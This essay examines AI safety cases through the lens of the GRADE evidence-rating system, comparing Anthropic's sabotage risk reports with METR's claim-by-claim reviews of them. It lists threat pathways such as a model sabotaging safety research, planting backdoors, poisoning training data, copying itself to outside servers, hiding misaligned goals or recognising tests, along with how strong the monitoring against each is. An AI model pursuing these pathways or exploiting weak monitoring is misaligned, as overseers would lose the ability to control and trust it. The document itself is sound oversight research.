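The papers that introduced safety cases for frontier AI justified them by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record supports AI safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods those industries used. Otherwise, they argue, developers should describe their work as presenting evidence at deployment.

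In other industries, the safety case rests on risk management that starts before development and continues until the system is retired. Engineers identify hazards and eliminate those they can. They reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Engineers record this process in a hazard log and explain it in the safety argument.

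Feakins and colleagues apply the process to a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This knowledge comes from the training data, which is too large for developers to filter completely. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this works imperfectly, so they also train it to reason about safety rules. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. A safety case that began with tests of the finished model would miss most of these decisions.

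Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent in Clymer and colleagues' framework, which is limited to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who would decide. Under the international definition they use, a hazard is any potential source of harm, regardless of severity.

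They also criticize a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards over time, which would undo one of the main advantages of safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues show that AI safety cases leave out much of what other industries do, but they don't show that including it would make AI systems safer. They acknowledge that some of the AI papers discuss development, though briefly. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which call for safety documentation before a training run continues, also partly address their critique.

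The critique matters for claim-by-claim rating because ratings cover only the claims a developer chooses to make. A company could carefully rate ten subclaims about its final tests but make none about its training data or the design choices it rejected.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that the levels AI companies set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, may be equivalent to integrity levels. Industry standards usually define integrity levels, whereas the companies' levels are voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues propose developing shared standards for the hazards these levels cover. Such standards could include targets like Weaver's, such as requiring at least moderate certainty about safeguards before a company sells a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

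## Claim ratings in Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, and METR published a review that rated 16 of the report's claims one by one. Apart from the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case, METR's review is the closest current practice comes to GRADE. Anthropic has since published three more reports of this kind, and METR has reviewed at least part of each.

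### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage" to mean misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". The report was practice for a document that Anthropic's policy would require only for more capable models.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. They wanted only to describe the risk as they saw it. The document still has the structure of a safety case, with three general claims about Opus 4:

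1. It is "unreliable at highly complex tasks", especially those that require it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, it is "not capable of reliably hiding its reasoning or otherwise covering its tracks".
3. It is "unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that are stable across interactions", although it may misbehave in rare, isolated contexts.

Anthropic based the first claim on test results and everyday errors, including mistakes in two-digit arithmetic. For the second, it used three tests and the record of earlier models. It said it was not highly confident that the tests had drawn out everything Opus 4 could do. For the third, it relied mainly on an audit with more than a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. For each claim, Anthropic also asked whether the model could have distorted the evidence through deliberate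 deception, and judged this very unlikely.

### Strong, moderate and weak factors

Anthropic then considered nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each one it listed mitigating factors and labelled them "Strong", "Moderate" or "Weak".

| Pathway | Misaligned actions needed | Lack of propensity | Monitoring | Other strong or moderate factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly in general | Many, simple | Strong | Weak | Limited reliance on AI for this research |
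| Sabotaging selected safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Planting backdoors in code for later models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Leaking the developer's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Copying itself to an outside server | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes, security and limited ability |
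| Running an unauthorised copy inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use there |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate | Limited use there |

The labels describe how much each factor contributes to Anthropic's assurance that a pathway is not a major risk, so they depend on the pathway as well as the evidence. The claim that Opus 4 lacks stable dangerous goals is rated strong against poor research in general, which would require the model to misbehave repeatedly, but only moderate against a leak, which could happen in a single odd conversation. Similarly, the same trial can receive different GRADE ratings for death and stroke.

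A label of "weak" can mean that the evidence is poor or that the safeguard itself gives limited protection. Anthropic gave it to a test of whether Opus 4 could underperform on research unnoticed, because the test was too hard to run well for its result to be reliable. A better test would help there. Anthropic also gave the label to internal limits on access to secrets, because most technical staff have broad access anyway. The evidence that those limits are weak may be excellent. A GRADE-style scheme would rate the size of the protection separately from the certainty about it.

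Anthropic states no rule for getting from these labels to its verdict of "very low". Five of the nine pathways have no strong factor, so the verdict depends on an unstated judgement that several moderate factors are enough. Leaks have the weakest protection, and Anthropic called them the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident. Anthropic did not let leaks determine the overall verdict, because it expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways. This argument about severity is reasonable, but the three-step scale does not measure severity.

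Anthropic also did not say what probability "very low" stands for. It wrote that its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise estimate. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the risk is above or below a limit such as the 1 in 10 million per year that Buhl and colleagues sketched.

Anthropic went further than GRADE requires in one respect, by listing the assumptions behind the report and, for each, an event that would cast doubt on it. These events show when to reassess the evidence, which will become indirect as models improve. For example, the report would need another look if a new method let a model halve Opus 4's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests, or if Anthropic deployed a model where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Under these conditions, the report covered Opus 4.1 but not the later Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

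### How the claims changed in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with four general claims and eight pathways. That February it also carried the sabotage claims over into a broader risk report covering several categories of catastrophe. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has eight main claims about misalignment, some with numbered subclaims.

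| Subject | Opus 4, 2025 | Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Mythos 5 and "Model 2", August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks | "unreliable" | Has "limits" in carrying out complex long-term plans | No separate claim |
| Concealment | "not capable" of reliably hiding its reasoning | "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" | "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" |
| Dangerous goals | "unlikely" to have stable ones | "relatively unlikely" under current training, and tests "found no evidence" | Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" |

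The claims about ability became weaker as the models became stronger, going from "not capable" to "very unlikely to be capable" to "unlikely". These are different claims about different models, so the words are not points on one scale, but the direction is clear. By August Anthropic also had a separate claim that the expected harm from *known* misalignment was low, which implies that its models had some.

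The eight pathways that Anthropic considered for Opus 4.6 do not include the leak pathway, which had been the least protected in 2025. A reader who compared only the two overall verdicts, both "very low", would not notice the omission.

In 2025 Anthropic declined to argue that its list of nine threat pathways was exhaustive. The August 2026 report makes "Threat modeling is sufficient" a separate claim, so a reviewer can now challenge the sideclaim about completeness, which GRADE leaves unrated.

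One part of the August argument implies a rule for combining subclaims. Four subclaims support the claim that unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Two are that it is "unlikely", based on earlier models and on the alignment assessment. The other two, about training, are that it is only "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the subclaims, which makes sense only if they are partly independent. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and two of the subclaims would each lower the chance of such misalignment to 30% on their own, while the other two would each lower it to 15%. If all four are independent, together they lower it to about 0.6%. If they all depend on the same tests, it could stay at 15%. How much the four overlap therefore matters more than the exact wording of any one of them.

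Anthropic worked out this structure only for misalignment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the August report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally. METR's most serious disagreements with Anthropic have been about automated research.

### What METR rated

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each claim under three headings. Two cover the report's reasoning ("analytical rigor") and whether the report provides enough information. The third covers whether METR agrees with the claim, based on the report or anything else METR knows. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, uses the same headings but renames the middle rating from "Non-critical" to "Significant issue(s)".

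| Claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| **The risk from Opus 4 is very low** | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
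| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 has limits that make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| **The risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible** | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |

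METR's confidence in Anthropic's reasoning fell between the two reviews. It found significant problems with the reasoning for 3 of 16 claims in 2025 and for 7 of 15 in March 2026. It fully agreed with 14 claims in the first review and 10 in the second.

Splitting the claim about goals made the weak point easier to find. With the 2025 wording, METR could only "mostly agree" with both parts at once. Once they were separated, it could readily agree that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous goals, because that is a statement about the tests. It was uncertain whether the tests would have found such goals if they existed. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, METR accepted the measured claim and doubted the inference to the useful one.

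METR could also show which conclusions this doubt affected. Three pathways for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the alignment assessment: poor safety research, poisoned training data and skewed government decisions. METR marked these three "Mostly agree" and fully agreed about the other five.

METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic questioned only the people who had given worrying answers, the follow-up could only reduce the number of such answers.

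METR calls a flaw "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. A poorly supported claim can therefore get the middle mark because the conclusion does not depend on it. This makes the marks harder to reuse, since a company that wanted to use Opus 4.6 for another purpose might depend on that claim. GRADE panels instead rate the evidence for an outcome first and then consider whether the decision depends on it.

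METR's 2025 review also used risk terms loosely, agreeing in one place that the risk was "low" and in another that it was "very low". The difference was newsworthy ten months later, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after that summer's cybersecurity incidents.

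### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR gave only "Mostly agree" to three of the eight pathways for Opus 4.6, yet it agreed outright that the overall risk was very low. GRADE's lowest-rating rule would not allow this. METR attributed its overall judgment to evidence from outside the report, writing that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

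The clearest example is METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The section relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own later tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

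METR can mark an argument down and still agree with its claim, because a badly argued claim can be true. GRADE reviewers likewise rate all the evidence they can find, not just the evidence a drug company cites. METR's separate marks for the argument and the claim make its position clear, whereas a single grade would have been misleadingly high or low.

Evidence from deployment arrives too late to justify the decision to deploy. If METR had reviewed the same argument the day before release, it would have had to rely on the parts it found weak. A few weeks without incident are also weak evidence against rare catastrophes, or against harm that develops slowly and out of sight, such as poor safety research. They are stronger evidence that the model had no dramatic abilities that everyone missed.

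In 2025 METR discounted the flaws for a different reason. It doubted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, at least where the reasoning was simple, but it did not think this created much risk, because the model was too limited to do much harm anyway. The claim that the model was limited served as a backup for the claim METR doubted. That backup gets weaker with each generation of models, so the same flaw would matter more in a later report.

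### One claim read through GRADE

The following rating is an illustration, not METR's or Anthropic's judgement. It covers the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. A reviewer would first have to define "very unlikely", which here means a chance below 5%.

| GRADE criterion | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | Testers controlled the conditions, and a bad result could have contradicted the claim |
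| Risk of bias | Down one | Anthropic ran much of the assessment itself, and an earlier Claude model did most of the grading in one set of trap scenarios |
| Inconsistency | None | Other tests found misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, but METR considered it low in severity |
| Indirectness | Down one | METR expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected behaviour |
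| Imprecision | None, but borderline | The trap scenarios had small samples |
| Selective reporting | None | Anthropic first left out one test score it considered uninformative, then disclosed that it was low |
| **Certainty** | **Low** | |

METR listed three significant issues with this claim, all under "analytical rigor". The GRADE version separates two problems that need different remedies. Independent graders would address the bias, and a study of how the model behaves when it recognises a test would address the indirectness. Fixing either problem would raise the rating to moderate. METR recommended a study of this kind and suggested reserving some tests that nobody may use to improve the model, so that a good score on them would be stronger evidence.

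Another reviewer might take off two levels for indirectness, because recognising a test could affect nearly every scenario in the assessment. The claim would then be rated "very low".

Some of METR's findings don't fit neatly under any criterion. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6's true performance was probably worse than the published score. This supports the claim, because it suggests the model is less capable of sabotage. But it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A rater who considered only the direction of the bias, as reviewers did with the primaquine trials, would miss this loss of confidence in the other experiments.

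### Redacted evidence

GRADE's footnotes let readers check a rating for themselves. Redaction limits this, and it has grown along with METR's access.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic's review changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | The full report, an internal review and answers to questions | Review before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | The full report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR made one minor point less specific |
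| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions, only minor edits |
| November 2026, automated research | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first two reports had few redactions. METR assessed the redactions by their scope, their stated reasons, how they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement. METR thought the 2025 redactions were justified, and it objected only to details of the five in the Opus 4.6 report. For instance, it said that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Some ratings still depended on information the public cannot see. METR dropped or softened several criticisms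 after Anthropic answered them in private.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was a lighter review, based only on the internal version of the August report.

The problem became much larger in November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely but could not disclose most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the risks in question, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

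It would help if raters gave each claim two ratings, one based on everything they saw and one based only on what the public can see. If a claim were rated moderate on the first and very low on the second, readers would know they were relying on trust. METR did something close to this in May, when it said what it would have concluded from the report alone.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private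 report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own measurement, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7.

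Anthropic's sentence may therefore have been true. But in GRADE's terms, the interval crosses the threshold, so a reviewer would lower the rating of any claim that the factor was above or below two. The evidence is also somewhat indirect, because an index of capabilities doesn't directly measure how fast researchers work. In the public sentence, Anthropic gave an estimate but left out its uncertainty. A required certainty rating beside the claim would have made this omission harder.

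A one-word risk rating can also hide a change in certainty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. METR's May review gives the February conclusion as "very low" for models up to Opus 4.6, so the two accounts disagree on whether the rating had changed.

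METR had anticipated part of this problem in May, when it objected that Anthropic's argument covered only full automation of research and left out the danger of a large acceleration before that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) kept the objection even after accounting for Anthropic's planned changes. Ratings would not have revealed this gap, since they cover only the claims a developer makes.

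### Who does the rating

Anthropic's own staff assigned the labels "strong", "moderate" and "weak", so the company that built the safeguards also judged them. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, reviewed the 2025 report in parallel with METR. The August 2026 report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude. A model may well find mistakes in an argument about itself, but its approval is little evidence that the argument is sound, because the argument is meant to settle whether people can trust the model.

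METR is more independent. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies sell use of a model), which METR used mostly for data analysis. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and often for evidence. For its September 2026 summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends from its own Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

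Anthropic could veto some reviews, which created a risk like publication bias in medicine because readers cannot count reviews that a company suppressed. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared. METR wanted Anthropic to have only the right to redact future reviews, and the November reviews describe only that right.

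In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning to look harmless. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

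Independence does not help with flaws that nobody has found yet. The same security blog reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a gap that had existed for eleven months in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, and retroactively worsened an earlier risk rating.

### OpenAI's safety cases

By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, follows up the company's early guidelines for safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI arranges its safeguards by stage. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, staff then use them under close monitoring, and OpenAI adds protections against misuse when the public gets access. OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents.

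This structure is used to judge whether a model is ready for the next stage, which is closer to GRADE's recommendation than to its ratings of evidence. It does not require a certainty rating for each claim. Under the September guidelines, a colleague must write a dissent, which could expose weak claims but need not cover all of them or use a common scale.

Some of OpenAI's statements would be easy to rate. The company says, for example, that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That claim has a threshold, and anyone with access could test it. Readers would learn from a rating whether OpenAI had stopped one job in a planned test or hundreds under realistic conditions. A claim such as "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" is harder to rate because nobody has said what result would count against it.

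### More paperwork, same decision

The obvious objection to this process is that it produces documents but changes nothing. The 2025 report took six months and required information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of lead author Bowman's talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). That report was about 60 pages long, and the August 2026 report is 186. METR stated an overall view in four of its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026 and November 2026, and each time it agreed with the main conclusion about risk. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks before METR finished reviewing it.

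Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially, and to change how Anthropic trains models so that the models' written reasoning is easier to trust. An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report removed another eight issues, two of them significant. Disclosure also has value for outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming.

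These benefits came from the questions and the written criticisms, and the ratings may have added little. DeepMind's reviewers reached a similar view of their own grades. But the ratings took little extra effort once the reviewers had done the work. METR's marks for the Opus 4.6 report fit into three short tables, and a reader can use them to find the one claim out of 15 that METR was uncertain about without reading the other twenty pages.

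No public evidence shows that a rating of any single claim has led Anthropic to delay or withhold a model. Axios reported that the company did not plan to release "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos, but that does not show that the ratings were the reason. The ratings would be more likely to affect a release if Anthropic stated beforehand how certain each claim needed to be, and if METR finished its review before the model went on sale.
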